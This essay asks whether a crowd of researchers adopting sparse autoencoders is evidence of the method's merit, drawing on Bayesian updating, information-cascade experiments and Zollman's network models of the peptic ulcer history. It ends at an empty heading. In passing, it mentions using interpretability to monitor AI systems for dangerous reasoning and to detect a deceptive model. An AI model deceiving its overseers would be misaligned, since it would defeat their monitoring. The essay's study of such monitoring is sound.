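# Concentration of research effort as evidence for an interpretability method

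## What it means for a crowd of researchers to be evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Those computations develop during training, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the network performs well. Developers design the training process but mostly do not know how the resulting network works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues start from this lack of understanding. They hope that a better understanding would let people monitor AI systems for dangerous reasoning, predict their behaviour in new situations and control them better.

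In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a promising interpretability method in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the internal activity of a small language model into thousands of pieces, and argued that a person could make sense of the typical piece. Other researchers quickly took up the method. In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them, and the team's Neel Nanda, in a conference talk titled *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), called the method "a big focus" of recent work in the field. But in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found that SAEs did worse in their tests than a much simpler method, and speculated that the field had over-invested.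 Should an observer in the middle of 2024 who could not test an SAE, but could see how many researchers were working on them, have become more confident in the method, and if so, by how much?

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation per position. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would have a single function, so that they could describe a network one neuron at a time. Some neurons do have a single function, but many are like the one Bricken and colleagues describe, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

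The usual explanation starts from features, which are properties of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as the text being in Korean, often as directions in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons, stronger on some inputs and weaker on others. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at once, but each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) recently challenged this hypothesis, which most SAE work took for granted.

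If superposition holds, somebody has to recover the directions from the activations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Write x for the list of activations at one position. From x the SAE computes entries f₁ to fₘ, none of them below zero and most of them exactly zero, and then rebuilds the list as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

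Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, m is the size of the dictionary, each d is one of its directions (all of length one), each f is the strength of that direction in this particular input, and b is an offset that stays the same for every input. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, x held 512 numbers and m was 4,096. Training adjusts the directions, the offset and the rule for computing the entries so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations (8 billion in their case):

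‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ is a number the researcher picks to set its price. Without a penalty the problem has no definite answer, because a dictionary with more directions than there are neurons can rebuild the same x in endless ways; the penalty favours the ways that use few entries. A common variant called TopK, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe alongside the original, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and leaves only the reconstruction error to minimise. (A relative of the SAE, the transcoder, learns to imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding activations.)

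Neither objective measures meaning, so an SAE can score well without its entries matching anything the model uses or a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and reported finding nothing satisfactory. Researchers without such a number have more reason than most to look at what other researchers are doing.

The simpler method in the DeepMind test was the linear probe. To build one, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A probe therefore finds a direction for a concept chosen beforehand, while an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them. Because probes take little compute, they are a natural baseline, a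 simpler or randomised method that a new method must beat before its success counts in its favour. Researchers compare methods on downstream tasks, which are practical jobs, such as detecting harmful requests, where they can see whether a method succeeds.

### Three claims a crowd might support

"SAEs are good" can mean that the method finds structure that is really in the model (the structure claim), that it helps with a downstream task (the usefulness claim), or that it deserves the next researcher's time (the pursuit claim).

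An SAE's usefulness doesn't depend only on how accurately it captures a model's structure. Smith and colleagues think current SAEs are far from capturing a model's true concepts. They are unsure whether "true concepts" exist, but point out that a decent approximation might be enough to detect a deceptive model. Conversely, an SAE might describe a model faithfully and still be poor at detecting harmful requests if the model has no single feature for harmful intent.

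The pursuit claim is further removed still. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated it from the others in 1977. As Fischer recounts in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists choose which theory to treat "as if it were true", from the context of pursuit, in which they ask which one to work on. He judged pursuit by how quickly a research tradition was solving problems. On that account, a tradition can be acceptable without being worth pursuing, and the reverse. Lichtenstein (2021) takes this further in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, arguing that a programme can also be worth pursuing because its questions are important or because it gives a scientist something sensible to do next.

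The pursuit claim could be true of SAEs in 2026 even though the claims about structure and usefulness are in doubt. On structure, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs in an artificial setting where the true features were known, and the SAEs recovered 9% of them. On usefulness, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent SAE successes with simple baselines. Yet the researcher who blogs as agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, argues for continuing, on the grounds that SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding a model's concepts and that many engineering ideas remain untried. Even Smith and colleagues expect further SAE work to be valuable if it aims to understand the method's limitations.

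In the opposite case, suppose SAEs recovered every feature and beat every probe, and fifty groups were already working to remove the last per cent of reconstruction error. The claims about structure and usefulness would both be true, but a fifty-first group would probably learn more by working on something else. A crowd may therefore be a sign of merit, which supports the pursuit claim, but it also uses up the easy discoveries, which counts against the claim.

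Choosing to work on a method is different from asserting that it works. Lichtenstein argues that when scientists split between rival programmes, they often disagree about which theory is worth pursuing, even when they seem to disagree about which is more successful. The same distinction should apply when they agree. A researcher might take up SAEs in 2024 thinking "this probably fails, but we could find out in six months", and an outside observer would count that person as a supporter.

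### How far to update

Take any one of the three claims and suppose that an observer sees concentration, a large share of a field's people, papers or money going to one method. Probability theory gives the rule for what to do with that:

odds after seeing the crowd = odds before × P(crowd if the claim is true) ÷ P(crowd if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the crowd is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, even a large crowd does not change our confidence in the claim.

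Suppose, for illustration, that an observer is 30% confident that a method is good, and that crowds form around 60% of good methods and 40% of poor ones. Out of a hundred such methods, 30 are good and 18 of those draw a crowd, while 70 are poor and 28 of those draw a crowd. So 18 of the 46 crowded methods are good, and seeing a crowd raises the observer's confidence from 30% to about 39%. The increase is small because good methods are only 1.5 times as likely as poor ones to draw a crowd. For the crowd alone to raise confidence to 90%, that ratio would have to be 21. If good methods still drew crowds 60% of the time, poor ones would have to draw them less than 3% of the time.

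When researchers choose a method independently, each choice is evidence that the method is good, and many choices together can be strong evidence. Suppose each researcher has a 60% chance of picking the method if it is good and a 40% chance if it is poor, and an observer starts out 30% confident that it is good. Each independent pick multiplies the odds that the method is good by 1.5, so ten picks multiply them by about 58 and raise the observer's confidence to 96%. If nine of the ten researchers copied the first, only the first pick adds evidence, and the observer's confidence should rise to just 39%.

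*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the condition that separates these cases, for a layperson deciding how much weight to give to agreement among experts. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement contributes a factor equal to the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. A person who agrees with X only 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, also contributes a factor of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

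The observer needs a reason to think that Y would have dropped out if X had been wrong. Y might have run a separate experiment, or might have heard X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that those objections failed. In the SAE case, Y would be someone who trained an autoencoder on a different model and would have abandoned the method if the entries had made no sense. Herding means choosing a method because others chose it, without adding evidence of one's own. It fails this test, even though it can be sensible behaviour. In an information cascade, for example, each person rationally ignores their private evidence and copies those before them.

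### What else draws a crowd

Researchers are drawn to methods for reasons besides merit. Suppose that half the time, outside factors attract a crowd to a method regardless of its quality, and that the 60% and 40% apply the rest of the time. Good methods then draw crowds 80% of the time and poor ones 70%. The ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.14, and the observer who began at 30% ends at 33%. Possible outside factors are not hard to find for SAEs.

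Free tools can draw researchers to a method whether or not it works well. DeepMind released a set of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) called Gemma Scope, and anyone can type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which SAE entries activate. These tools make an SAE project the quickest option for a student, even if the entries don't mean much. People do tend to build tools for methods they believe in, so the tools are some evidence for the method. But that evidence comes from the toolmakers' judgement, and later users don't add to it just by using the tools.

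Starting research on SAEs was also cheap. A researcher can train six small SAEs on a modest language model and test a new variant for about a dollar of computing, and the objective gives them a score to improve. Experiments can be just as cheap, and scores can rise just as easily, when the method is poor as when it is good. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, the DeepMind team admitted that it was unclear how to interpret improvements in that score.

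A famous laboratory's example can also attract researchers to a method. Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge constantly because researchers had turned up the SAE entry for the bridge. agarriga lists it among the reasons for the method's popularity. Such a demonstration can draw people to a weak method too, since a dictionary can contain one vivid entry even if it is full of bad ones. A long-standing sceptic, commenting under the DeepMind essay, blamed the field's "genius worship culture" and said the outcome had been foreseeable. That is harsh, and a good laboratory's judgement does deserve weight, but it should be counted once rather than again for every researcher who followed it.

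agarriga gives even more credit to mentoring: Nanda's charisma, and the sheer number of young researchers he was supervising. When a mentor steers twelve students towards a method, one decision shows up in the head count as thirteen people, and it would do so just as reliably if the mentor were wrong.

Ease of publication attracts researchers more slowly. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues noted that there were few negative results about SAEs on downstream tasks, and that the promising results each came from a single example, compared against baselines of varying rigour. If favourable findings are easier to publish, newcomers see a run of successes, much as they would if the method were mediocre. Goldman warns of a related bias that can affect a whole discipline, whose members may overstate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. Outsiders have little chance of spotting this bias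 because everyone they could ask belongs to the field.

Most of this is testimony from insiders, which gives it some value, but none of it measures how strong the outside pull was. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "for historical reasons" the field was strongly fixated on one level of abstraction, neurons and SAE directions, and that it ought to be more diverse.

### The crowd's choice and the crowd's results

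A crowd also produces experiments, and these are separate evidence with likelihood ratios of their own. The same channels that swell a head count can produce very good experiments. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in Nanda's stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, which makes them part of the crowd that mentoring drew. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described being taken in by promising SAE results, again and again, until they found a stronger baseline and the gains disappeared. They add that "we really wanted SAEs to win". Their choice of topic told an observer almost nothing about SAEs. Their finding told an observer a fair amount, the more so because it went against their hopes. (It is not fully independent of the DeepMind test, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan are authors of both.)

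Output alone doesn't count as results in this sense. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but later wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether the method could produce interpretable representations. They had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and that improvement was about as likely whether or not SAEs would prove useful.

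Once there are informative tests, the number of researchers using a method loses most of its remaining value as evidence. An observer who becomes more confident because of a favourable experiment, and then more confident again because two hundred people read about it and joined in, has counted the same experiment twice. But the number of researchers does affect how to interpret a shortage of successes. Smith and colleagues did not regard any single negative result as decisive, including their own. They were more worried by the lack of compelling cases where SAEs beat the baselines, because they thought somebody should have found some by then if SAEs were a big step forward. That inference would be weak if only three people had tried the method for a month, and it gets stronger as more groups search for such cases.

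## The urn experiment: how a crowd can form on two people's evidence

Sensible people who care only about being right can end up copying one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently worked out how. In both models, people choose one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not the private evidence behind those choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues' model is simpler, and experimenters later turned it into a game with urns.

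An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns, with equal chances. The blue urn holds six blue balls and three red ones, and the red urn holds the reverse. Players take turns. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn was picked. Players are paid for guessing correctly. The probability that a ball's colour matches the urn, written p in the model, is 2/3.

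In research, the blue urn corresponds to a good method and the red urn to a poor one. The ball is whatever private evidence a researcher has, such as a pilot experiment or a hunch, and the guess is the decision to adopt the method or not.

### Why the third player ignores her own ball

Ana goes first. Her ball is her only evidence, so she guesses its colour. Say she guesses blue. Everyone else can now work out that she drew a blue ball.

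Ben goes second. If he draws blue, he guesses blue. If he draws red, he knows that one ball of each colour has been drawn, so the two urns are equally likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume he then tosses a coin to choose his guess.

Carla goes third. She has heard two blue guesses, and she draws a red ball. She knows that Ana drew blue. Ben probably did too, but he may have drawn red and tossed a coin. So she asks how often Ana and Ben would both guess blue with each urn:

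- With the blue urn, they both draw blue with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Ana draws blue and Ben red with probability 2/9, and half of those times Ben's coin comes up blue, which adds 1/9. The total is 5/9.
- With the red urn, they both draw blue with probability 1/9. Ana draws blue and Ben red with probability 2/9, and the coin again adds half of that, 1/9. The total is 2/9.

Two blue guesses are therefore 2.5 times as likely with the blue urn as with the red one. Carla's own red ball is only twice as likely with the red urn as with the blue one. Dividing 2.5 by 2 gives odds of 1.25 to 1 in favour of blue, so she should guess blue even though her own ball is red. She would also have guessed blue if her ball had been blue.

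Dev, who goes fourth, knows that Carla would have guessed blue whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. That leaves him in the same position she was in, and he should also guess blue whatever he draws. So should everyone after him, and this pattern is called an information cascade. Even the hundredth player has only Ana's and Ben's guesses and their own ball to go on.

If Ben had guessed red after Ana guessed blue, everyone would have known that he drew red. The two draws would have cancelled out, and Carla would have been in the same position as the first player. The game continues this way until both players in a pair make the same guess. With p = 2/3, a pair's guesses differ 2/9 of the time, so the chance that ten players finish without starting a cascade is about one in 1,800.

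Banerjee gives an example of how much evidence a cascade can waste. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and all start out believing that A is very slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Ninety-nine of them then get a private hint in favour of B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, so she goes by the slight initial preference and chooses A. All hundred end up at A, though their pooled hints would have made it practically certain that B was better. Copying was the right decision for the second person, but if she had followed her own hint, the third would have gone to B and so would the rest.

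### What the crowd is worth as evidence

For any p, with coin tosses in a tie, the probabilities after two players are:

- a correct cascade: p(1 + p)/2
- a wrong cascade: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2
- no cascade yet: p(1 − p)

With p = 2/3 these come to 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. Players who are not yet in a cascade start again with the same chances, so in the long run five cascades in seven, or about 71%, are correct. Ana, judging from her own ball alone, is right 67% of the time.

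Suppose an observer arrives late and finds a long line of people all guessing blue. A blue cascade forms 5/7 of the time with the blue urn and 2/7 of the time with the red one, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favor of the blue urn, regardless of how many people are in the line.

The figure depends on how people behave in a tie. If Ben always goes with his own ball then, his agreement with Ana means that he drew the same colour. Two blue guesses would have a probability of 4/9 if the urn is blue and 1/9 if it is red. The ratio is 4, the same as for seeing two blue balls directly, and only one cascade in five is wrong. The table applies these ratios to an observer who was 30% confident in blue beforehand.

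| What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One blue ball | 2 | 46% |
| A blue cascade of any size, if players toss a coin in a tie | 2.5 | 52% |
| A blue cascade of any size, if players trust their own ball in a tie | 4 | 63% |
| Ten independent guesses, all blue | 1,024 | 99.8% |

Better private evidence makes a cascade more reliable, but the cascade still wastes evidence. If each ball were right 90% of the time, a cascade with coin tosses would be wrong about 6% of the time and would have a likelihood ratio of 15.5. One such ball has a ratio of 9, and two that agree have a ratio of 81.

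The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician Condorcet. He proved in 1785 that if judges vote independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each judge is right two-thirds of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right 74% of the time, which is already better than a cascade of a thousand people. The majority is right 88% of the time in a jury of eleven, and more than 99.9% of the time in a jury of 101.

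When judges are independent, the strength of their evidence depends on the margin between the two sides. Each vote in the margin doubles the odds, so a 60–40 split among a hundred judges multiplies the odds by about a million, while a unanimous cascade of a hundred multiplies them by only 2.5 or 4. Unanimity is even some reason for suspicion. Ten independent players with two-thirds balls all guess the right urn less than 2% of the time, because some of them will usually draw the wrong colour. If nearly everyone in a field agrees on a question where each person's own evidence was weak, many of them have probably copied others.

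### What players do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the game with real players in 1997. Six people guessed in turn, each with private evidence that was right two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth player in 64% of 45 runs, and formed but then broke in another 27%. The players followed less reliably than Carla and Dev did. They went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own evidence contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time even when their evidence agreed with it.

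Those lapses make a real crowd somewhat more informative than the model's crowd. If the rates are exactly 25% and 5%, a player joins a blue cascade 88% of the time when the urn is blue and 82% when it is red. Each follower therefore multiplies the odds that the urn is blue by about 1.08, and it takes nine followers to match the evidence from one independent ball. A player who breaks away divides the odds by about 1.57, which cancels out nearly six followers.

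Six players are too few to show whether a cascade lasts in the long run. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with sequences of 20 or 40 players, in which each ball indicated the correct urn 5/9 or 6/9 of the time, depending on the run. The model predicted that practically every run would settle into one cascade and stay there. At least one cascade formed in each of the 322 runs, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. With 40 players and balls that were right 5/9 of the time, a typical run had seven or eight cascades.

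Cascades in these games broke without anyone publishing anything, because some players acted on their own ball even when it contradicted the cascade. In 84% of the breaks that Goeree and colleagues recorded, the player who broke away had drawn such a ball. The next players could reasonably treat the break as new information and start using their own balls again. After a break, more than 21% of wrong cascades gave way to a correct one, while fewer than 6% of correct cascades gave way to a wrong one. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes the same mechanism outside the laboratory. If enough people resist the popular option and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to switch, and the better option can gain ground even if only a small minority chose it at first.

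Perhaps people don't copy enough. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that the average player went against private evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A player who only wanted to be right would switch at any odds above 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players didn't do it. Carla's odds were 1.25 to 1, so by this measure the average participant in her place would have stuck with the red ball.

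Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment under the same title, think this overstates the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the private evidence from the data, although the experimenters had told the players what it was. Using the true figures and a slightly different pool of about 30,000 decisions, they found that players who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. The average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1, and the odds in Carla's case are still lower than that.

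So the stubbornness seems to be real, though smaller than it first looked. It costs the stubborn player money, but it gives everybody further back in the line better evidence. This is mildly good news for an observer of crowds, because 2.5 is probably too low for a line of real people. But I would not extend this far beyond the laboratory, where each player is simply given a ball.

### Where research resembles the game

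A researcher thinking about sparse autoencoders in early 2024 could see that other groups had taken them up, but mostly couldn't see the hunches and half-finished pilot runs behind those decisions. The researcher knew less than Carla in one respect, because she hears every guess, while a group that tries a method for a month and quietly drops it leaves no public trace.

Bikhchandani and colleagues apply the model to science. They point out that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory, so people have to accept the decisions of others. They therefore expect a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. The model also implies that a respected leader who chooses first, with slightly better evidence than the others, can leave everyone from the third person onwards worse off. Suppose the first player's evidence is right 70% of the time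 and everyone else's two-thirds of the time. When Ben's evidence conflicts with Ana's, he now copies her instead of facing a tie, because hers is better. The whole crowd's agreement then gives only as much evidence as her signal, a ratio of 2.3. If the leader's evidence were equally good or slightly worse, Ben would use his own at least some of the time.

Tonsillectomy may be a real case. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice, and in England in 1938 some regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate. Bikhchandani and colleagues interpret these differences as local cascades, and suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. Local differences in training might also explain the regional rates. Banerjee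 reaches a similar remedy by calculating that, in a large enough population, people do better on average if the first several choosers cannot see each other's choices.

Gathering private evidence in research takes weeks or months of work. Neither 1992 model includes this effort, but both papers discuss it, and it makes copying more attractive. Banerjee expects people to "free ride" on the ideas of others, and Bikhchandani and colleagues expect them to gather information only until a cascade starts. This is the main reason to doubt that researchers would be as stubborn as the laboratory players. A player who already holds a red ball may be reluctant to ignore it, but a doctoral student who has not yet tried a method has no evidence of their own to ignore.

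Other differences work against cascades. Ben can only guess blue or red, while a research group can give a method an afternoon, one student or its whole budget. Banerjee notes that herding depends on choices being too coarse to reveal what people know. If everybody could announce a finely graded estimate, later people could recover the evidence behind it, and the estimates would converge on the truth. An observer therefore learns more from how much time and money each group put into a method than from the number of groups. Academia also rewards being first. In Banerjee's analysis, a large enough reward for originality means it takes a bigger crowd to make people abandon their own evidence, but a modest reward changes little.

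The largest difference between the experiment and research is that researchers publish results as well as choices. A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of public information can break it. Suppose that a thousand people have guessed blue, with ties decided by coin toss, and someone then publishes a finding that favours red by a factor of 1.9, slightly weaker evidence than one ball. The odds for blue fall from 2.5 to about 1.3, regardless of how many people have joined the cascade. The next player will now guess the colour they draw, so guesses again depend on private evidence.

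Occasional findings of this sort make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a thousand players, each with evidence that is right three-quarters of the time. Without any publication, the last player has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

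Those percentages assume that unfavourable signals are as likely to be published as favourable ones. Research on sparse autoencoders did not clearly meet that condition before 2025, because negative results on practical tasks were still scarce. If only favourable results are published, a wrong cascade can survive any number of publications. Even when results are published honestly, people who all read the same discouraging early result may all abandon a good method, a risk that the urn game leaves out.

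## Peptic ulcers: when sharing results makes a community settle too early

In the urn game, people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them, so publishing the evidence helps. But published evidence can also mislead a whole field if everyone reads the same unlucky experiment and stops investigating. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), built a computer model in which researchers share their results honestly but still sometimes abandon the better of two methods. In 2010 he published a second version that used the history of peptic ulcers as its main example.

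### Palmer's biopsies

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, caused mainly by the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Researchers proposed a bacterial cause as early as 1875, and others began to suspect excess stomach acid at about the same time. In Zollman's account, researchers took both ideas seriously until 1954, when Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported on stomach biopsies from more than a thousand people. Palmer found no bacteria living in the samples and concluded that the bacteria seen in earlier studies came from contamination. Other researchers found this convincing and concentrated on acid.

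Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly (accounts differ on which). A silver stain would have shown them, but pathologists at the time used silver mainly on nerve tissue, so leaving it out was not an obvious mistake. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation despite his result. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

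By 1978 specialists were reporting that acid treatments controlled ulcers without curing them. The next year Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. Most colleagues didn't believe they caused ulcers. Out of frustration, Warren's collaborator Barry Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria. He fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Replications eventually convinced the field, and Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

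Zollman thinks the large, careful study that led researchers to drop the bacterial theory was too influential. He doesn't blame any individual researcher for trusting it, since we would praise them for doing so if the acid theory had been true. But if fewer people had read the study, or more had doubted it, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria.

### Had the field already moved on?

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on bacteria when Palmer published. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers, and analysed the text of the 162 they could obtain and use. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed them among other possible causes. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared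 in 145.

The figure for acid is weaker evidence than it looks, because a paper about the stomach will probably mention acid whatever its author thinks about ulcers. The figure for bacteria is stronger evidence. If the bacterial theory had many active supporters in the decade before Palmer, more than one paper in 162 should have discussed it at any length. The search may have missed some relevant papers, because it left out other languages, PubMed holds few papers from 1943 and 1944, and software rather than people had assigned the subject labels to 80 of the 186 initial results.

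Radomski and colleagues suggest several earlier reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. One early bacteriologist, Edward Rosenow, believed that the bacteria spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended cutting out the infected tissue. This idea had lost credibility by 1940. From 1943, surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this seemed to work. Then the war brought a wave of ulcers among soldiers, which turned attention to stress.

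They also find the usual story implausible. Freedberg and Barron had pointed out in 1940 that the type of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer even cited their paper. If Palmer's study was so widely read, someone should have noticed the problem, because more readers would include more critics. Other examples that could replace the ulcer case are hard to find too. Scientists neglected Mendel's genetics and continental drift for a long time, but it isn't clear that they did so because a misleading result had spread too widely.

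If this is right, Zollman's mechanism is a real possibility but lacks a good historical example. The ulcer history is still useful for judging what a concentration of researchers is evidence for. By 1950 most ulcer researchers were working on acid, and they had decent evidence that reducing acid helped patients. But the number of people working on acid was hardly any evidence against a bacterial cause, because almost nobody was looking for bacteria.

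### How the model works

Zollman adapted the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Imagine a group of doctors with an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor sees the results of certain colleagues, called neighbours. The simulation then runs like this:

1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
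2. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new treatment to their next 1,000 patients. The others use the old one.
3. Each doctor updates on their own results and their neighbours' results, using the same odds rule that an observer of crowds would use.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nobody uses the new treatment, or until everybody is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

In the standard setting, the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, and the doctors know that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In the 2010 version, nobody knows either treatment's success rate, and each doctor starts with a spread of guesses about both.

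These doctors are honest, they reason correctly about the results they see, and they always use the treatment that looks best to them. The trouble comes from step 2, because results on a treatment come only from the doctors who use it. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Once the last doctor gives up on the new treatment, results on it stop arriving and nobody in the model has a reason to go back. If results arrived whatever the doctors believed, a run of bad luck would eventually wash out. (Real fields are less rigid, and interpretability researchers have gone back to at least one approach they had set aside.)

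### Ten unlucky trials

A smaller example shows how easily a researcher can abandon a better method. Suppose everyone knows that an old method succeeds 50% of the time, and the new one has a true success rate of 55%. A researcher who considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely tries the new method ten times. After s successes, her best estimate of its rate is (s + 1)/12. Six successes give 58%, five give exactly 50%, and four give 42%. If she sticks with the new method when her estimate is exactly 50%, she drops it after four successes or fewer, which happens about 26% of the time.

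Suppose nine colleagues started with the same view and all read about her ten trials. They drop the method too, so the field has abandoned it.

An observer who sees only that everyone has left should not conclude much. If the new method's true rate had been 45%, four or fewer successes would have occurred about 50% of the time. Everyone leaving is therefore only 1.9 times as likely if the method is five points worse as it is if the method is five points better, and this ratio is the same whether ten researchers left or a thousand.

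More data helps, though perhaps not as much as one would expect. Suppose ten researchers run ten trials each and pool the results. The new method gets fewer than 50 successes in the 100 trials about 13% of the time, and then all ten drop it. If they don't share, each has a 26% chance of dropping it, so each is more likely to decide wrongly, but the chance that all ten drop it is only about one in 670,000. On average about seven carry on, and the others can return to the method if they eventually hear about the later results, so complete isolation would also be a mistake.

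Zollman gives an example in which the results are only mildly discouraging. Four researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two test it. Each gets a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. Once they share these results, even the most optimistic of the four is down to 46%, and nobody continues. If the treatment is better, this has a 16% chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another round.

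### Fewer links, slower agreement

Zollman compared three networks, running the simulation 10,000 times for each network at each size. In the ring, each doctor sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is a ring with one doctor in the middle who exchanges results with everybody. In the complete network, every doctor sees everybody's results. Doctors found the better treatment most often in the ring and least often in the complete network. With ten doctors, they succeeded about 97% of the time in the ring and about 89% in the complete network.

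These figures also show how strong a consensus is as evidence for an outsider. If the new treatment is worse, the community almost always ends up with the old one. If the new treatment is better, the complete network still ends up with the old one 11% of the time, and the ring 3% of the time. Unanimous use of the old treatment is therefore evidence that it is better, with a likelihood ratio of about 9 in the complete network and about 33 in the ring. Both are well above the 2.5 for an urn cascade, because the doctors have seen actual results.

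If all doctors use the new treatment, that is close to proof that it is better, because they keep testing it as they use it. The same reasoning applies to a research field only if using a method also tests it, and much of the early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did little to test them.

Zollman tested every possible network of three to six doctors and found that the main factor was the total number of links. How unequally the doctors shared those links made no difference, so the doctor in the middle of the wheel does not seem to be the cause, even though that doctor can mislead everyone at once. In most of the best networks, removing any single link would have split the group in two.

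He also compared the complete six-doctor network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, four times as many doctors changed treatment in the complete network. When only one doctor was still using the new treatment, that doctor was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network. But good results also spread slowly through a sparse network, so the most reliable networks tended to take longest to reach agreement.

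Stubbornness, like missing links, can keep a community from settling too early. Zollman's 2010 paper describes three people who start with the same estimate of a success rate but hold it with different degrees of conviction. After each sees eight successes in twelve trials, their estimates are 60%, 56% and 52%, from least to most stubborn. A community of people like the most stubborn one won't abandon a method over one bad batch of results, even if they all read about it. When Zollman gave seven doctors very strong initial beliefs, as if they had already seen thousands of cases, the ranking of networks reversed and the complete network did best by far.

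The ring did worse when its doctors were stubborn, because they heard little from one another and often had not agreed even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it pursues several approaches before settling on one. Either stubbornness or sparse links can provide this, but the two together may make the disagreement permanent.

### Only when the problem is hard

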